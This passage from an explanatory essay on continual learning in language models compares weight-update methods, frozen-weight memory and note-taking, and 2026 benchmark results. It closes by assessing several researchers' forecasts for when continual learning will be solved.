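This protects the original model, but not necessarily what the adapter has learned. If engineers keep one adapter for each task, storage grows with the number of tasks and the system has to choose the right adapter each time. If a single adapter keeps learning, all its tasks have to share the same small set of weights. SEAL trained only a small set of added weights, and its accuracy on earlier passages still declined. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that restricting training in this way probably reduces interference.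 But a small set of weights can change a model's answers a lot, and *RL's Razor* found that change in the answers predicts forgetting much better than change in the weights.

Lin and colleagues introduced sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025. It gives the model a large table of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. Training on new data updates only the slots that the data activate most. Suppose the table has a million slots and each new fact changes 100 of them at random. Two facts then share only 0.01 slots on average, so learning one rarely disturbs the other. After 10,000 facts, however, the average slot has changed once, and new facts increasingly overwrite old ones. Related facts would start to interfere sooner because they tend to activate the same slots.

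### Updates in a product

Some companies already update their models using data from their users. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has trained its Composer model this way by reinforcement learning, with updates as often as every five hours. That rate would amount to about 1,750 updates a year.

That is close to the 2,000 tasks over which Dohare and colleagues' image network lost its advantage, but the two sequences are quite different. A batch pooled from many users contains many kinds of work, and the next batch probably contains a similar mixture, so this is closer to shuffled training than to a stream in which one subject replaces another. The company can also test each new version before releasing it and return to an old one if something goes wrong.

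Frequent updates therefore show that learning from use can be practical, but not that one model can keep adapting to a single user for years, through changes of job and programming language, without a reset. Pooling also doesn't protect a skill that almost no user currently needs, because no batch would contain it.

### Learning with the weights frozen

A developer can avoid damage to the weights by never changing them. The model then learns from its context, which is the text it can read at one time, and from notes it writes for later. This kind of learning works immediately, and people can read, correct or delete the notes.

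Freezing the weights moves the stability-plasticity dilemma into the notes, which are still part of the system's memory. If the context holds 200,000 tokens and each lesson takes 200, the model can read at most 1,000 lessons at once. Beyond that, the system needs a way to find the relevant ones, and if storage is also limited, it must delete some to make room for new ones.

Some researchers doubt that notes could ever replace weight updates for new and difficult concepts. They imagine a language model trained on no text that mentions or relies on linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. They ask whether the model could solve problems that go beyond the books.

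Sceptics predict that a model with frozen weights couldn't learn a concept like eigenvectors. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student builds up these concepts over weeks as her brain changes, but a frozen model has to reconstruct them within a limited number of layers every time it produces a token. On this view, writing notes doesn't help, because the notes are more text about concepts the model can't understand. Training the model to imitate people who are learning wouldn't help either, they argue, because it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effects of millions of changes in a learner's brain.

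The strongest reply is that each token a model writes goes back to its first layer. A long chain of reasoning can therefore take many more steps than the model has layers, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that it can use later. But each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The model can also reread its earlier tokens, but its early layers can't directly use what its later layers computed about them.

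Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned to classify unfamiliar kinds of image with their weights frozen, which counts against the broadest version of the sceptical claim. But classifying images after 99 examples is far easier than building up a new branch of mathematics, so the result doesn't settle the thought experiment.

### When prompts are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. The researchers tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The other methods changed the model's weights or compressed its context.

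The model moved from tool use to finance questions and then to biology. GEPA raised the model's finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method compared that finished with all three scores at or above their starting points.

The methods ranked differently on updating facts. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and tested each method on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and runs from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, without a similar loss on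 unchanged ones.

In a third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise. The signal was weak and the rewards noisy, and reinforcement learning got worse. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years by the end, though the average covered fewer years as the test went on.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is reasonable for this model, but a larger one might use its instructions much better. Their version of self-distillation also took its teacher from the previous stage, which pulled the student back towards its old answers. In the original method, the teacher changes along with the student. This difference may partly explain the poor results on Wikipedia.

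In a final test, the models carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40%, but that model learned from a stronger model's successful attempts instead of its own experience. With either approach, the models still failed on most of the longer chains.

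### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Newer benchmarks test whether experience with earlier tasks helps a model with later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six kinds of problem, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover as it works. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

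The benchmark compares each system with a copy that starts every problem afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.25. This measure separates learning from the skill the model already had.

| System | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
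| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. But for GPT-5.4, retrieved memories gave nearly the same gain as the full history, so the table is better evidence that the full history beats notes than that it beats memory systems in general.

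Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and their memories sometimes contained false generalisations or outdated beliefs. Sonnet's notes carried over best when conditions changed, but the model adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history learned within each set of conditions but retained almost nothing useful for the next. The benchmark includes no method that updates weights, and its sequences contain only tens of problems, so it can't show whether weight updates would do better.

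Tasks can also interfere with each other through an agent's notes. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave a coding agent with frozen weights several recurring families of repair tasks. An instruction learned from one family could make the agent worse at another. Retrieving instructions only for the family they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further 27 randomly ordered streams, this method beat shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

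Results also depend on how the tasks are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. The difference between good and bad memory designs was clear on these streams but barely visible on ordinary ones. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field.

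More encouragingly, *SCLATE* (2026) shows that frozen models can learn something from experience. Across ten models and 346 rounds of tasks, every kind of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, so more memory doesn't reliably mean more learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of test to machine-learning research, where each task requires an agent to form hypotheses and run experiments.

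### The forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution in 2026 looks likely to be wrong. By October, published methods for updating weights had preserved a handful of skills over a few stages, and the best frozen system on Continual Learning Bench had achieved a quarter of the available gain. An AI company could have a better system that it hasn't described, but that would be hard to count as a solution until others could test it.

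It is too soon to judge Dario Amodei's forecast of a "good chance" within a year or two, which runs until early 2028. His suggestion that AI might get most of the way without continual learning is still plausible, since the agents in these tests do useful work with frozen weights. Patel's even-odds date of 2032 is harder to test with current benchmarks, because his example involved six months of work and most of these streams end after a few dozen tasks.
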